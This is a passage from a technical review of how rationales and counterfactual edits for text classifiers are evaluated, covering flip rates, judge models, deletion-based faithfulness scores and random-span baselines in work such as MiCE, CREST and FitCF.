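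To make a negative review positive, an editor should request the evidence for "negative" and rewrite it. The evidence for "positive" already supports the desired label, and rewriting it could make the task harder. When there are three labels, even the evidence for the current label may not be specific enough. For the classifier that counts complaints, the evidence for "negative" is "dull" and "wooden" whether the editor wants a neutral review or a positive one. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly point out that the highlights from Chang and colleagues' method explain a label against all the alternatives together, not against a particular one.

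Their own contrastive highlights do specify the alternative. The automatic version first looks for the longest selection of words from which the model predicts the other label. Removing the words outside this selection produces that label, so those words are close to what an editor needs. The smallest addition to the selection that restores the original prediction is a poorer guide, because adding other words may also restore it, as in the story about Siemens phones.

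One version of MaRC's objective highlights only words that indicate the chosen label and no other. Another highlights every word that supports the label, including words that also support other labels. If "slow" supports both "negative" and "neutral", an editor aiming for "neutral" might keep it, while an editor aiming for "positive" would probably change it.

### Two scores instead of one

Many explanation methods give each word a single importance score, which can hide the difference between words that suffice and words that must change. A common choice is the Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when a word is added, taken over every order in which the words can be added to an empty text. "Dull" has a Shapley value of 0.5 for both classifiers, even though it changes the either-word classifier's label only when added first and the both-words classifier's label only when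 added second.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives each word two scores. Necessity measures how often the prediction changes when the word is changed, sometimes along with other words. Sufficiency measures how often the prediction stays the same when the word is kept and others are changed. A trial that changes *k* words counts towards necessity with a weight of 1/*k*.

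In the either-word classifier, changing "dull" alone (weight 1) does not alter the prediction, but changing it together with "wooden" (weight 0.5) does. The necessity of "dull" is therefore 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33.

| Score for "dull" | Either-word classifier | Both-words classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Necessity | 0.33 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 0 |

Balkır and colleagues applied the sufficiency and necessity scores to hate speech classifiers. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful. It should have fairly high necessity, because replacing it with "oranges" gives a sentence that is not hate speech.

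To estimate the scores, they masked random sets of words and had a language model fill each gap with one to seven tokens. They trained this model only on neutral texts. Otherwise, it might have generated hateful text around the word "women", and the classifier's response to that text would have made "women" seem sufficient. They chose not to fill the gaps with BERT partly because it predicts the original word about half the time, which makes predictable words seem unimportant.

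They scored how sufficient and how necessary group names were for the classifiers' predictions on 120 hateful test sentences. They expected high sufficiency to go with errors on 90 neutral or positive mentions of a group, such as "I love" followed by its name, and low necessity to go with errors on 192 sentences that abused something other than a protected group, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." They report that the two scores corresponded to these different kinds of false alarm. A single score would not have separated them, but an editor would need to respond to them differently, because replacing a group's name is unlikely to change the prediction when the name's necessity is low.

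Mothilal and colleagues tested whether the features ranked highest by two popular attribution methods are the ones to change. The methods were LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour near one input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They used three datasets on income and credit. They measured necessity by letting only the chosen features vary and searching for inputs with a different prediction. They measured sufficiency by holding the chosen features fixed and letting all the others vary.

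The highest-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the datasets, Adult-Income and German-Credit, the search found more successful changes using features outside the top three than using any of the top three. It could also easily change the prediction while leaving one of the highest-ranked features unchanged. In a test on hospital admissions with more than 200 features, altering LIME's third-ranked feature produced more successful changes than altering its first.

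Attribution scores and successful edits can agree. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that a form of Shapley value matches how often each feature changes across successful edits, provided the edits meet certain conditions. Mothilal and colleagues' results suggest that common methods don't reliably agree without such conditions. Their evidence comes from tabular data, where features can vary separately, so the disagreement could be larger or smaller for trained extractors on text.

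## What does a changed prediction prove about the rationale?

If an editor rewrites only the words in a rationale and the prediction changes, this is weak evidence that the extractor found the words behind the original prediction until someone also tries rewriting a different part of the text, which might work just as well. The result also depends on what the editor wrote, how many versions it tried and which classifier scored them.

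### Counting changed predictions

The usual measure of success is the flip rate, or how often an edit changes the predicted label. Ross and colleagues use a slightly stricter version for MiCE, in which an edit succeeds only if the target model predicts the requested label. The two versions are equivalent when there are only two labels, but with more than two, an edit can change the prediction to a label other than the requested one.

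Treviso and colleagues turn the flip rate into a score for rationales, which they call counterfactual simulability. Let *C* be a classifier, *z*ₙ its rationale for the text *x*ₙ, and *G* an editor that blanks out the rationale and fills the gaps. Over *N* texts, the score is

(1/*N*) Σₙ [*C*(*x*ₙ) ≠ *C*(*G*(*x*ₙ, *z*ₙ))]

where the bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The name comes from tests of whether people can use an explanation to predict what a model will do, although nobody predicts anything here. *C* is the extractor and predictor together, so it selects a new rationale from the edited text before labelling it. The target model is therefore also the judge.

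The table shows the scores, in percent, for extractors that Treviso and colleagues trained with and without edited texts. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Training data | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 81.2 ± 2.8 | 70.0 ± 0.4 |
| Human edits added | 80.5 ± 4.2 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |
| CREST edits added | 84.5 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.5 |
| CREST edits in two flows | 86.4 ± 1.6 | 70.7 ± 0.3 |

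Treviso and colleagues take a high score to mean that the rationale marks the parts of the text where edits change the prediction. Their two-flow method raised the score by about five points on film reviews and by less than one point on sentence pairs.

But they report no comparison with random spans. A score of 81.2% would be impressive if rewriting random spans of the same length changed 40% of predictions, but not if it changed 80%.

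The gain on film reviews has another possible explanation. The models in the last two rows were trained to give CREST's edited texts their new labels, so they may change their predictions more readily on texts from a similar editor, wherever the blanks are. Consistent with this, adding CREST's edits as ordinary training data raised the score by 3.4 points, although nothing in that method acts directly on the rationale, while adding human edits did not raise it. The edited texts had a small weight in the two-flow training loss, so this may explain only part of the gain. One could test this by giving the editor each extractor's spans in turn and using the same classifier to evaluate all the edits.

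### When the search almost always succeeds

Ross and colleagues removed parts of MiCE to see which ones mattered. They tested it on IMDB film reviews, newsgroup posts on six topics, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. They measured edit size as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original text.

| How the editor practised | IMDB: flip rate, edit size | Newsgroups: flip rate, edit size | RACE: flip rate, edit size |
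|---|---|---|---|
| On gradient-chosen blanks | 1.000, 0.173 | 0.992, 0.261 | 0.915, 0.331 |
| On random blanks | 1.000, 0.257 | 0.968, 0.378 | 0.799, 0.440 |
| No practice | 0.995, 0.360 | 0.941, 0.418 | – |

In all three rows, MiCE used gradients to choose the blanks when making edits. The random blanks in the second row were used only to train the editor. The first two rows therefore differ in how the editor was trained, and they don't provide the missing comparison with random spans.

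Gradient-chosen blanks give the editor more training on words that depend on the label, and they resemble the gaps it will later fill. The editor trained on them needed edits about a third smaller on film reviews and succeeded on roughly 570 more of the 4,934 RACE questions. A flip rate can evidently rise by twelve points without any improvement in how the spans are chosen.

MiCE's flip rate on film reviews is close to 100% whatever Ross and colleagues remove from the method. Even when the editor received no label during training or editing, MiCE changed 99.4% of the predictions, because its search tries so many versions of each review.

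A hypothetical example shows why repeated attempts are a problem. Suppose a single attempt to fill the blanks flips the prediction 30% of the time when the blanks cover the rationale and 10% of the time when they cover random spans. If the attempts are independent, the flip rates over repeated attempts are as follows.

| Attempts per text | Rationale | Random spans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
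| 15 | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

MiCE can generate 60 versions in its first round alone. Real attempts on the same review are not independent, so convergence would be slower, but a long enough search can still hide a threefold difference between good and bad spans. Edit size is more informative here because it can vary even when every edit succeeds, though the ablations show that it also depends heavily on the editor.

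Looking at many edits together may reveal more than the flip rate does. Ross and colleagues examined 902 film reviews with very small edits and identified the words that MiCE removed or inserted more often than their overall frequency would predict. In edits towards a positive label, "4/10" ranked first among the removed words, ahead of "ridiculous" and "horrible". In edits towards a negative label, the removed words included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". This is decent evidence that the target model relies on numerical ratings, which a developer could investigate further. But the counts also depend on how MiCE works, because it could remove only the words that the gradients had selected, and the inserted words partly reflect what the editor tends to write.

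### Equal budgets, one edit each

Treviso and colleagues compare CREST's extractor with MiCE's gradients, leaving out MiCE's search. Both systems blank out the same share of words and use T5-small as the editor. This setup comes closer to comparing the spans themselves. The table shows validity, the percentage of edits to which an outside RoBERTa classifier assigns the intended label, then edit distance.

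| Source of the edit | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| MiCE, 30% blanked | 76.8, 0.39 | 77.3, 0.40 |
| CREST, 30% blanked | 75.8, 0.33 | 75.5, 0.29 |
| MiCE, 50% blanked | 83.2, 0.65 | 84.5, 0.52 |
| CREST, 50% blanked | 93.2, 0.66 | 81.2, 0.41 |
| People | 93.4, 0.14 | 93.9, 0.42 |

At 30%, CREST's trained extractor had no advantage in validity over gradients on either dataset, although its edits were somewhat smaller. At 50%, its validity was ten points higher on film reviews and three points lower on sentence pairs.

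The ten-point lead may come more from how well the editing models write than from which spans are masked. MiCE, which uses a gradient-based mask, produced edited reviews averaging 116 tokens at this budget, compared with 184 for the originals and 194 for CREST's versions. MiCE's edits were also much less fluent, as measured by GPT-2. Ross and colleagues had already noticed that T5's output sometimes degenerates when too much of the text is masked.

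Treviso and colleagues reasonably argue that systems should be compared at similar edit distances, which favours CREST. On SNLI, CREST at 50% and MiCE at 30% have nearly the same edit distance, and CREST leads by 81.2 to 77.3. But CREST's editor had more blanks to fill. It could restore some of the original words and change the ones that seemed most useful, so the editor also helped determine where the text changed.

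Much of CREST's rewriting was probably unnecessary, because human editors reached the same validity on film reviews as CREST at 50%, with about a fifth of the edit distance. Rewriting most of a review will probably change the decisive words, whether or not the extractor recognised them.

Validity also needs to be compared with what poor edits would achieve. The outside classifier labels 98% of the original film reviews correctly, so leaving every review unedited would give a validity of about 2%. Turning every review into meaningless text could give about 50%, because the classifier would have to guess between two labels. A validity of 75.8% is well above both, but some edits may have succeeded by destroying the evidence for the old label rather than adding convincing evidence for the new one.

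### Do more faithful words lead to better edits?

If rationales are useful guides to editing, more faithful ones should produce better edits. In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) report a strong correlation between faithfulness and edit quality. To find the words that mattered most to a BERT classifier, they used four attribution methods: LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one). They then gave the words to a language model and told it to change the text's label with as few edits as possible. In the full method, FitCF, the language model also receives examples of earlier edits, mostly ones that changed BERT's label.

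Wang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by faithfulness and by the quality of the resulting edits. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

On news stories, the rankings agreed completely (τ = 1) when faithfulness was measured by sufficiency. On film-review sentences, there were notable correlations with two other measures of faithfulness.

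But a ranking of four methods has a sample size of four, however many texts went into the scores. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly about 4% of the time. Three measures of faithfulness and two datasets gave six chances for this to happen. If the six were independent, the chance of at least one perfect correlation would be about 23%. They probably were not, but the figure shows roughly how little a τ of 1 proves here.

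The individual results are less consistent than the correlation suggests. These results are for FitCF on news stories, with Qwen2.5-72B as the language model. Comprehensiveness is the fall in BERT's prediction when the highest-scoring words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, so lower is better. The last column gives the flip rate when the language model received no important words.

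| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Flip rate | Edit distance | Flip rate, no words named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.12 | 0.12 | 77.0% | 0.99 | 41.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.03 | 42.0% | 0.33 | 37.5% |
| LIME | 0.53 | −0.01 | 45.0% | 0.35 | 40.7% |
| SHAP | 0.53 | −0.01 | 39.0% | 0.34 | 37.0% |

The least faithful method by both measures had by far the highest flip rate. Its edit distance of 0.99 means that the language model made almost as many changes as there were words in the story, and it is much easier to change a story's topic when the model can write a new story.

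The last column comes closer to isolating what the words contributed. For the three more faithful methods, naming the important words raised the flip rate by only 2.0 to 4.5 points. Cutting the example edits from ten to five lowered the flip rate to between 14% and 18%. On film-review sentences, the language model changed the label at least 93.5% of the time without any named words. Good examples evidently helped the language model far more than naming the words that mattered to BERT.

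This is unsurprising, because the prompt describes the words only as ones that "might be important". Unlike CREST's editor, the language model can ignore them and rewrite anything else.

The flip rate also doesn't use BERT's label for the final text. The extracted words explain BERT's prediction, but a language model edits the text, and the same model then reads the original and edited versions side by side and answers yes or no to whether the label has changed. With words from LIME, the flip rate on news stories was 95.5% when Llama3-8B did the editing and judging and 45.0% when Qwen2.5-72B did. The words came from the same source in both cases, so the source can't explain the fifty-point difference. We also can't tell from these figures whether the smaller model was a better editor or a more lenient judge.

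Wang and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold because BERT and the language models classify about equally well. Their accuracy was roughly equal on film reviews, but on news stories BERT reached 93% and the language models only 72% to 81%. Even models with equal accuracy could rely on different words.

### The choice of judge

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, measured how much the results depend on the judge. Various models labeled the same edited texts, and 90 recruited people labeled samples of them. The table shows the percentage of edits that changed the label according to each judge. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, made the 45 edits per dataset.

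| Judge | News stories | Film-review sentences | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the dataset | 31.1 | 86.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.2 | 84.4 | 71.1 |
| Phi4-14B | 66.7 | 93.3 | 66.7 |
| People | 80.0 | 62.2 | 100.0 |

BERT and people judged the same edits. On news stories, the edits appear to fail when judged by BERT but succeed when judged by people. On film-review sentences, they succeeded less often with people than with BERT.

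Wang and colleagues found that models agreed most closely with people when they were unrelated to the editor and had not been trained on the dataset. Models trained on the dataset agreed least, even though they were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts. Even the models that agreed most closely with people differed from them by 22.8% on average.

Some of the variation comes from how Wang and colleagues calculate the flip rate. They compare the judge's label for the edited text with the correct label for the original, so a judge's error on an unedited text would count as a flip. On ordinary news stories, Phi4's F1 score is about 80 and BERT's about 95. Phi4 might therefore show flips in about 20% of texts even without edits, and BERT in about 5%. That could explain some, but not most, of the 36-point gap between them. Comparing the judge's labels for both versions of each text would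 avoid the problem.

Human judgments are not a perfect standard either. In one edited story, the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson strikes out fourteen "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters" and ends a losing streak "in the stock market". It is hard to say whether this is now a business story. Wang and colleagues suspect that their annotators often relied on inserted keywords, which might explain the perfect score on sentence pairs.

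Wang and colleagues had training data in mind, where the question is whether the edit has changed the correct label. When an edit is used to explain a model's prediction, only that model's own label counts. Using an outside judge's labels instead could shift the measured flip rate by tens of points, even if the rationale, editor and target model stayed the same.

### The edit may work through other words

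Even when the new prediction comes from the target model, the changed words may not be the basis for it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, a study of models that explain their predictions in a sentence. They insert words into a text until the prediction changes, then check whether the new explanation mentions any of them. If it doesn't, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

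In one case, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second reads "A tall person in a suit." The model predicts that the second may or may not be true, with the explanation "Not all men are tall." When the editor changes "suit" to "blue suit", the model predicts a contradiction and gives the explanation "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue".

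That verdict is probably right, because a blue suit contradicts a black one. But if the word "blue" had somehow led the model to treat "tall" differently, the explanation would be accurate, though peculiar, and the change in the prediction would look the same.

Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an edit could make a model shift its focus to other parts of the input. They expect this to be rare, especially when an editor inserts words rather than deleting them, and leave the question to future work. Editing a rationale usually removes words as well as adding them, so their expectation may not apply to it.

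Such a shift occurred in the select-then-predict model described earlier, where changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" changed the prediction by making the extractor select "interesting". An editor was right to change "Iran", but the changed prediction doesn't mean that the model treats "Hawaii" as praise.

Atanasova and colleagues also measured how often random insertions change predictions. They inserted a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, trying four words at each of four positions. On sentence pairs, at least one of the sixteen attempts changed the prediction in 35% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. A trained editor with the same number of attempts succeeded in 50% to 60% of cases. On a set of common-sense questions, the ranges were 39% to 52% for random words and 50% to 54% for the trained editor.

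Some of these changes are reasonable, since adding an adjective to a sentence can affect whether it follows from another. But more than a third of the predictions changed even though nobody chose the position or the word for its relevance. The trained editor also wrote at random positions, so its advantage came from the words it wrote. Testing a rationale instead requires comparing the same editor's edits at different positions.

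### A controlled test

Take 1,000 reviews, a target model and an extractor with a budget of 20%. For each review, an experimenter could make three copies and blank out different words in each:

- the rationale;
- matched random spans, equal to the rationale in number and length but placed anywhere in the review;
- unselected spans, matched in the same way but placed entirely outside the rationale.

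The same editor fills the blanks in each copy once, aiming for the same new label. The target model then labels the edited copies. If it contains an extractor, the extractor first selects a new rationale from each one. To reduce the effect of luck, the experimenter can repeat the procedure with new random spans and fillings, and should average the results because keeping only the best edit would turn the repetition into a search.

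MiCE's editor did better after being trained on the kind of blank it would later fill. An editor trained only on blanked-out rationales would likewise have an unfair advantage when it rewrites the rationale, so it should be trained on random blanks or a mixture of the two.

Here are four possible sets of flip rates, all invented.

| Rationale | Matched random | Unselected | Likely interpretation |
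|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35% | 28% | The rationale is a good place to edit |
| 80% | 78% | 77% | The editor can change the label from almost anywhere |
| 30% | 45% | 52% | The words to change are mostly outside the rationale |
| 12% | 10% | 9% | The test cannot distinguish the spans |

The first two cases would look the same in a paper that reported only the first column, but in the second case a random choice of words would work almost as well as the extractor.

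The third pattern could occur if the extractor used "Iran" to classify a review but passed "disappointed" to the predictor, and it might also occur if the extractor mostly selected full stops. The flip rate for random spans lies between the other two because some of these spans overlap with the rationale by chance. A larger budget would increase the overlap, which is a reason to include the unselected spans as well.

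The last pattern has at least two explanations. The editor may be too weak to change the label whichever words it rewrites, or the review may repeat its evidence, as when either "dull" or "wooden" is enough for a negative label. To tell these apart, the experimenter could have the editor rewrite the rationale and the unselected spans together. If the flip rate jumped to 70%, repeated evidence would be the more likely explanation, though having more blanks to fill would also make the label easier to flip. If the rate stayed near 12%, the experimenter would need a better editor before drawing any conclusion about the extractor.

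Because every review appears in every condition, the experimenter can also compare results review by review. The first pattern might break down like this for one set of random spans:

| | Random edit succeeds | Random edit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale edit succeeds | 300 | 500 |
| Rationale edit fails | 50 | 150 |

Editing the rationale clearly works better overall than editing random spans, since only the rationale edit changes the prediction in 500 reviews and only the random edit does in 50. But in 300 of the 800 reviews where editing the rationale works, editing random spans works too. So even with a good extractor, a changed prediction in a single review may have little to do with where the edit was made.

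The experimenter should also record edit distance in each condition. Equal budgets limit how many words an editor can replace, but the editor may fill one blank with a single word and another with a whole sentence. FitCF's result with gradients shows that a high flip rate can be misleading when the edits are much larger.

Random spans are also a fairly weak baseline. A rationale for a film review tends to contain adjectives, while random spans contain many words like "the" and "of". An editor can express a new opinion more naturally by replacing an adjective, so the rationale might outperform random spans even if the target model did not rely on the original word. Matching the spans by part of speech would make the comparison stricter. For "disappointed", the experimenter would choose another adjective outside the rationale.

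An even harder comparison would use rationales from an extractor trained for a different target model. If that model had never learned to associate Iran with bad reviews, its rationale might well be "disappointed". If rewriting that word changed the first model's predictions as often as rewriting the first model's own rationale did, the first model's extractor would have found words that matter in film reviews generally, rather than anything particular to the model it was supposed to explain.

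## What do deletion tests and planted answers add?

A controlled edit test can show whether rewriting the rationale works better than rewriting other spans, but the result still depends on what the editor writes. Deletion tests avoid this dependence because they remove words without replacing them, then measure how the target model's prediction changes. They take little compute, but they often leave ungrammatical text, which the model may handle oddly. In a planted-answer test, a researcher trains a model to depend on a chosen word and then checks whether an explanation method finds it.

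### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard deletion scores come from ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Let *m*(*x*)ⱼ be the probability that the target model gives to *j*, the label it predicts for the full text *x*. For a rationale *r*, the scores are

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* ∖ *r*)ⱼ

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r*)ⱼ

where *x* ∖ *r* is the text without the rationale. Both measure a fall in probability, so a good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is unfortunate, because a low score means that the rationale is sufficient.)

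The toy model from the first section gives the full review about Iran a total of −5. The probability of "negative" for a total *s* is 1/(1 + exp(*s*)), which is 0.99 here.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disappointed | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Iran | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.998 | −0.004 |
| the | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

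Comprehensiveness is more useful for planning an edit because, like an editor, it leaves the rest of the review in place. Deleting "Iran" lowers the probability to 0.27 and changes the label, so replacing it with a neutral word such as "Hawaii" should change the label too. The score of 0.04 for "disappointed" suggests that a neutral replacement won't change the label, but a stronger one such as "superb" still might.

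Sufficiency is a poorer guide, since "disappointed" does fairly well on it and is still the wrong word to change.

Comprehensiveness can also be negative, meaning that removing the words raises the model's confidence. In the toy model, this happens with "interesting". An editor aiming for a positive review should probably keep such words, since they already support the new label.

A large fall in probability does not always change the predicted label. In a two-way task, a model that starts at 0.99 keeps its prediction after a fall of 0.45, but if it starts at 0.55, a fall of just over 0.05 changes the prediction. An average comprehensiveness score therefore can't be converted directly into a flip rate.

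Many explanation methods rank words without saying how many belong to the rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. But an editor who can change only a fixed share of the words needs the result for that share, which can differ greatly from the average. Suppose one ranking produces a fall of 0.5 at every cut-off, and another produces falls of 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. Both average 0.5, but the first is much better for an editor who may change 5% of the words, and the second is better for one who may change 20%.

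DeYoung and colleagues did not compute either score for models with a trained extractor. They considered those rationales inherently faithful and reported only their agreement with human highlights. But an extractor can use one word to make its selection and output a different word, so these models need a deletion test too. When testing the full model, the extractor has to select again from the shortened text.

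### When deletion leaves broken text

Removing "disappointed" from the review leaves "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only that it's so short." Ordinary reviews contain few sentences like this, so if the confidence of a classifier trained on them falls, the cause could be the missing opinion or the strange grammar.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trace the clearest version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues, but they don't think it goes far enough. They argue that, for a particular trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the fall. Their own objection is that the model's response may have little to do with what it learned.

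They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To score a word, the tester replaces it with a mask token and compares the two predictions. But the mask token never appeared in the training data, so the model's prediction for it depends largely on the random starting weights and other settings. Suppose two training runs both give "disappointed" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The importance of "disappointed" is then 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second.

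Edited text is usually fluent, so a deletion score is useful for choosing edits only if the model's response to text broken by deletions predicts its response to a rewrite. FitCF's comparison of attribution methods is relevant here, but it covers only four methods, too few to answer the question.

#### Training the model on masked text

Hase and colleagues propose training models on masked text so that it is familiar to them. In each training batch, they add a second copy of every text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, with the rest masked. Across six datasets, this reduced test accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the models much more robust to missing words. Vafa and colleagues independently developed essentially the same method for language models.

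This is a good solution for someone about to train a classifier, but it helps less if they already have one, because retraining produces a different model, which may rely on different words. Hase and colleagues answer the older objection in a similar way, arguing that a model trained on the altered texts would be a different model.

The training masks also match sufficiency better than comprehensiveness. Sufficiency keeps 5% to 50% of the words, as the training copies do. Comprehensiveness keeps 50% to 95%, as do most editing budgets. The model was trained on full texts and on texts with at least half their words missing, so it may well handle what lies between, but it was not trained on reviews with only a tenth of their words missing.

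#### Retraining after the deletion

Another approach, ROAR, removes the supposedly important words from the data and trains a new model on what is left. Because the new model trains only on masked texts, they are not unusual inputs for it. If it performs much worse, the removed words contained information that it could not get from the remaining words.

Hase and colleagues note that ROAR can assess only a large set of explanations together, not the explanation of a single prediction. It also doesn't measure what the original classifier relied on, because it trains a new one. If someone deletes "Iran" from every review, the new classifier may learn to use "disappointed" and do equally well. "Iran" would then seem unimportant, although the original classifier depended on it. EVAL-X, the separate evaluator that Jethani and colleagues use, has a related weakness because it may respond differently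 from the target model.

#### Choosing what to put in the gap

A tester can cut words out, replace them with a mask token or a vector of zeros, hide them from the model's attention, or average the predictions over plausible substitutes. Hase and colleagues compared these five options and found that some produced less unusual inputs than others, but none helped nearly as much as training on masked text.

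Whether words are cut or masked may not matter much. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured sufficiency both ways for four language models and found similar scores. Earlier comparisons, including one by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh in 2024, had each used a single type of model. However, similar scores don't show that the edited inputs resemble normal text, since both kinds could be equally unlike the model's training data.

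Fluent replacement is meant to avoid leaving gaps in the text. LIME fits its simple linear model to versions of a text with random words deleted. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model fill the gaps, leaving every unmasked word unchanged. They generate twenty versions of each text. The language model tries to preserve the predicted label in half of them and to change it in the rest.

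They tested the method on 150 texts by comparing its word scores with human highlights. The table shows the area under the curve, which would be 0.5 for random scores.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues describe this as an improvement in faithfulness, but agreement with human highlights measures plausibility. They also kept only texts the classifier labelled correctly, which leaves out the mistakes a developer would most want explained.

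LIME's score of 0.255 is oddly far below chance. Reversing its ranking would raise the score to 0.745, and the same change would give 0.664 for toxic posts, both better than LIME-LLM's scores. One possible explanation is that LIME's scores always referred to the same label, whatever the classifier predicted. That would also fit the result of 0.510 on film reviews, half of which were positive and half negative. If this explanation is right, the gains over LIME are weak evidence for the value of fluent text.

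Fluent replacement also brings back the problem that deletion was meant to avoid. When the language model replaces "disappointed" with "delighted", the linear model records only that "disappointed" has gone, so it attributes the whole change in the prediction to the missing word, even if "delighted" caused most of it. Half of the replacements deliberately push towards another label, and for these Mihaila and colleagues prefer to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, which makes those words more likely to be rated important.

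### Comparing the scores with random words

A simpler precaution is to keep the deletion test and compare the effect of deleting the chosen words with that of deleting random ones. Random deletions also break the text, so broken text alone is unlikely to explain a large difference between the two.

DeYoung and colleagues reported scores for random rankings, averaged over ten runs. Each cell in this table gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency. FEVER is a set of factual claims to check against source texts, and e-SNLI contains sentence pairs.

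| Ranking | Film reviews | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129, 0.097 | 0.037, 0.122 | 0.105, 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142, 0.112 | 0.059, 0.136 | 0.180, 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187, 0.093 | 0.212, 0.014 | 0.437, 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058, 0.330 | 0.034, 0.122 | 0.081, 0.487 |

LIME does best throughout, and attention is barely distinguishable from chance on FEVER. A ranking can also beat random words on one score but not the other. Gradients on FEVER and attention on e-SNLI both do so on comprehensiveness but not on sufficiency. An editor has more reason to care about comprehensiveness, but a paper that reported only sufficiency would have rejected both rankings.

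On Evidence Inference, a set of articles about medical trials, attention agreed with doctors' highlights far better than random scores did, at 0.506 against 0.014. But removing the passages that attention scored highest had almost no effect on the model's confidence in its prediction. The drop in confidence, called comprehensiveness, was −0.002, against −0.001 for random scores.

The random baseline matters more when a model is tested on unfamiliar kinds of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on one set of reviews and computed the scores on others. They expected explanations to become less faithful, but the scores often rose.

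The table shows normalised comprehensiveness, which is roughly the drop in the predicted class's probability from removing the chosen words, divided by the drop from blanking the whole text. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input, and scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

| Trained on, tested on | Random | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
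|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, IMDB | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| IMDB, film-review sentences | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Instrument reviews, instrument reviews | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Instrument reviews, grocery reviews | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

DeepLift's score rose from 0.25 to 0.33 when the IMDB model was tested on film-review sentences. But the random score rose by more, so DeepLift's lead shrank from 0.09 to 0.06. For the instrument model, DeepLift went from 0.03 ahead of random to 0.02 behind. The model evidently became more sensitive to missing words in general. DeepLift can also trail random words on familiar text. On reviews of digital music, it scored 0.10 and random words scored 0.13, although the model had trained on reviews of the same kind.

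Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend relying on a method only where it beats the random baseline, as scaled attention did in every comparison. They add that a wider margin indicates a more faithful explanation. That seems reasonable when comparing methods on the same model and data, but less so across models, because the margin also depends on how each model reacts to gaps in its input.

#### Passages matched in number and length

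Random words may be a poor control for a rationale made of long passages. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used a stricter comparison on descriptions of clinical trials. The tasks included predicting whether a registered trial would finish or stop early and estimating how many people it would enrol.

Three models explained their own predictions for 250 trials per task. Two were language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-terra, which quoted up to five pieces of evidence. The third was Shen's "concept probe", a simple model that adds up weights for clinical concepts found in the text and cites a passage for each of the five largest. Shen deleted the cited passages and, separately, the same number of random passages of similar total length (within 25%).

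| Task and model | Change, cited passages deleted | Change, random passages deleted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion: concept probe | 0.133 | 0.051 | 2.6 |
| Completion: DeepSeek | 0.152 | 0.110 | 1.4 |
| Completion: GPT | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.2 |
| Enrolment: concept probe | 0.346 | 0.187 | 1.9 |
| Enrolment: DeepSeek | 0.512 | 0.282 | 1.8 |
| Enrolment: GPT | 0.442 | 0.244 | 1.8 |

(The changes for completion are in the predicted probability, and those for enrolment are in the logarithm of the estimate.)

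The concept probe comes out well ahead on completion once Shen accounts for how much predictions change when random passages are deleted. Deleting DeepSeek's evidence changed its prediction most, but deleting random passages also changed its predictions a lot. Without this control, DeepSeek's explanations would have seemed the most faithful.

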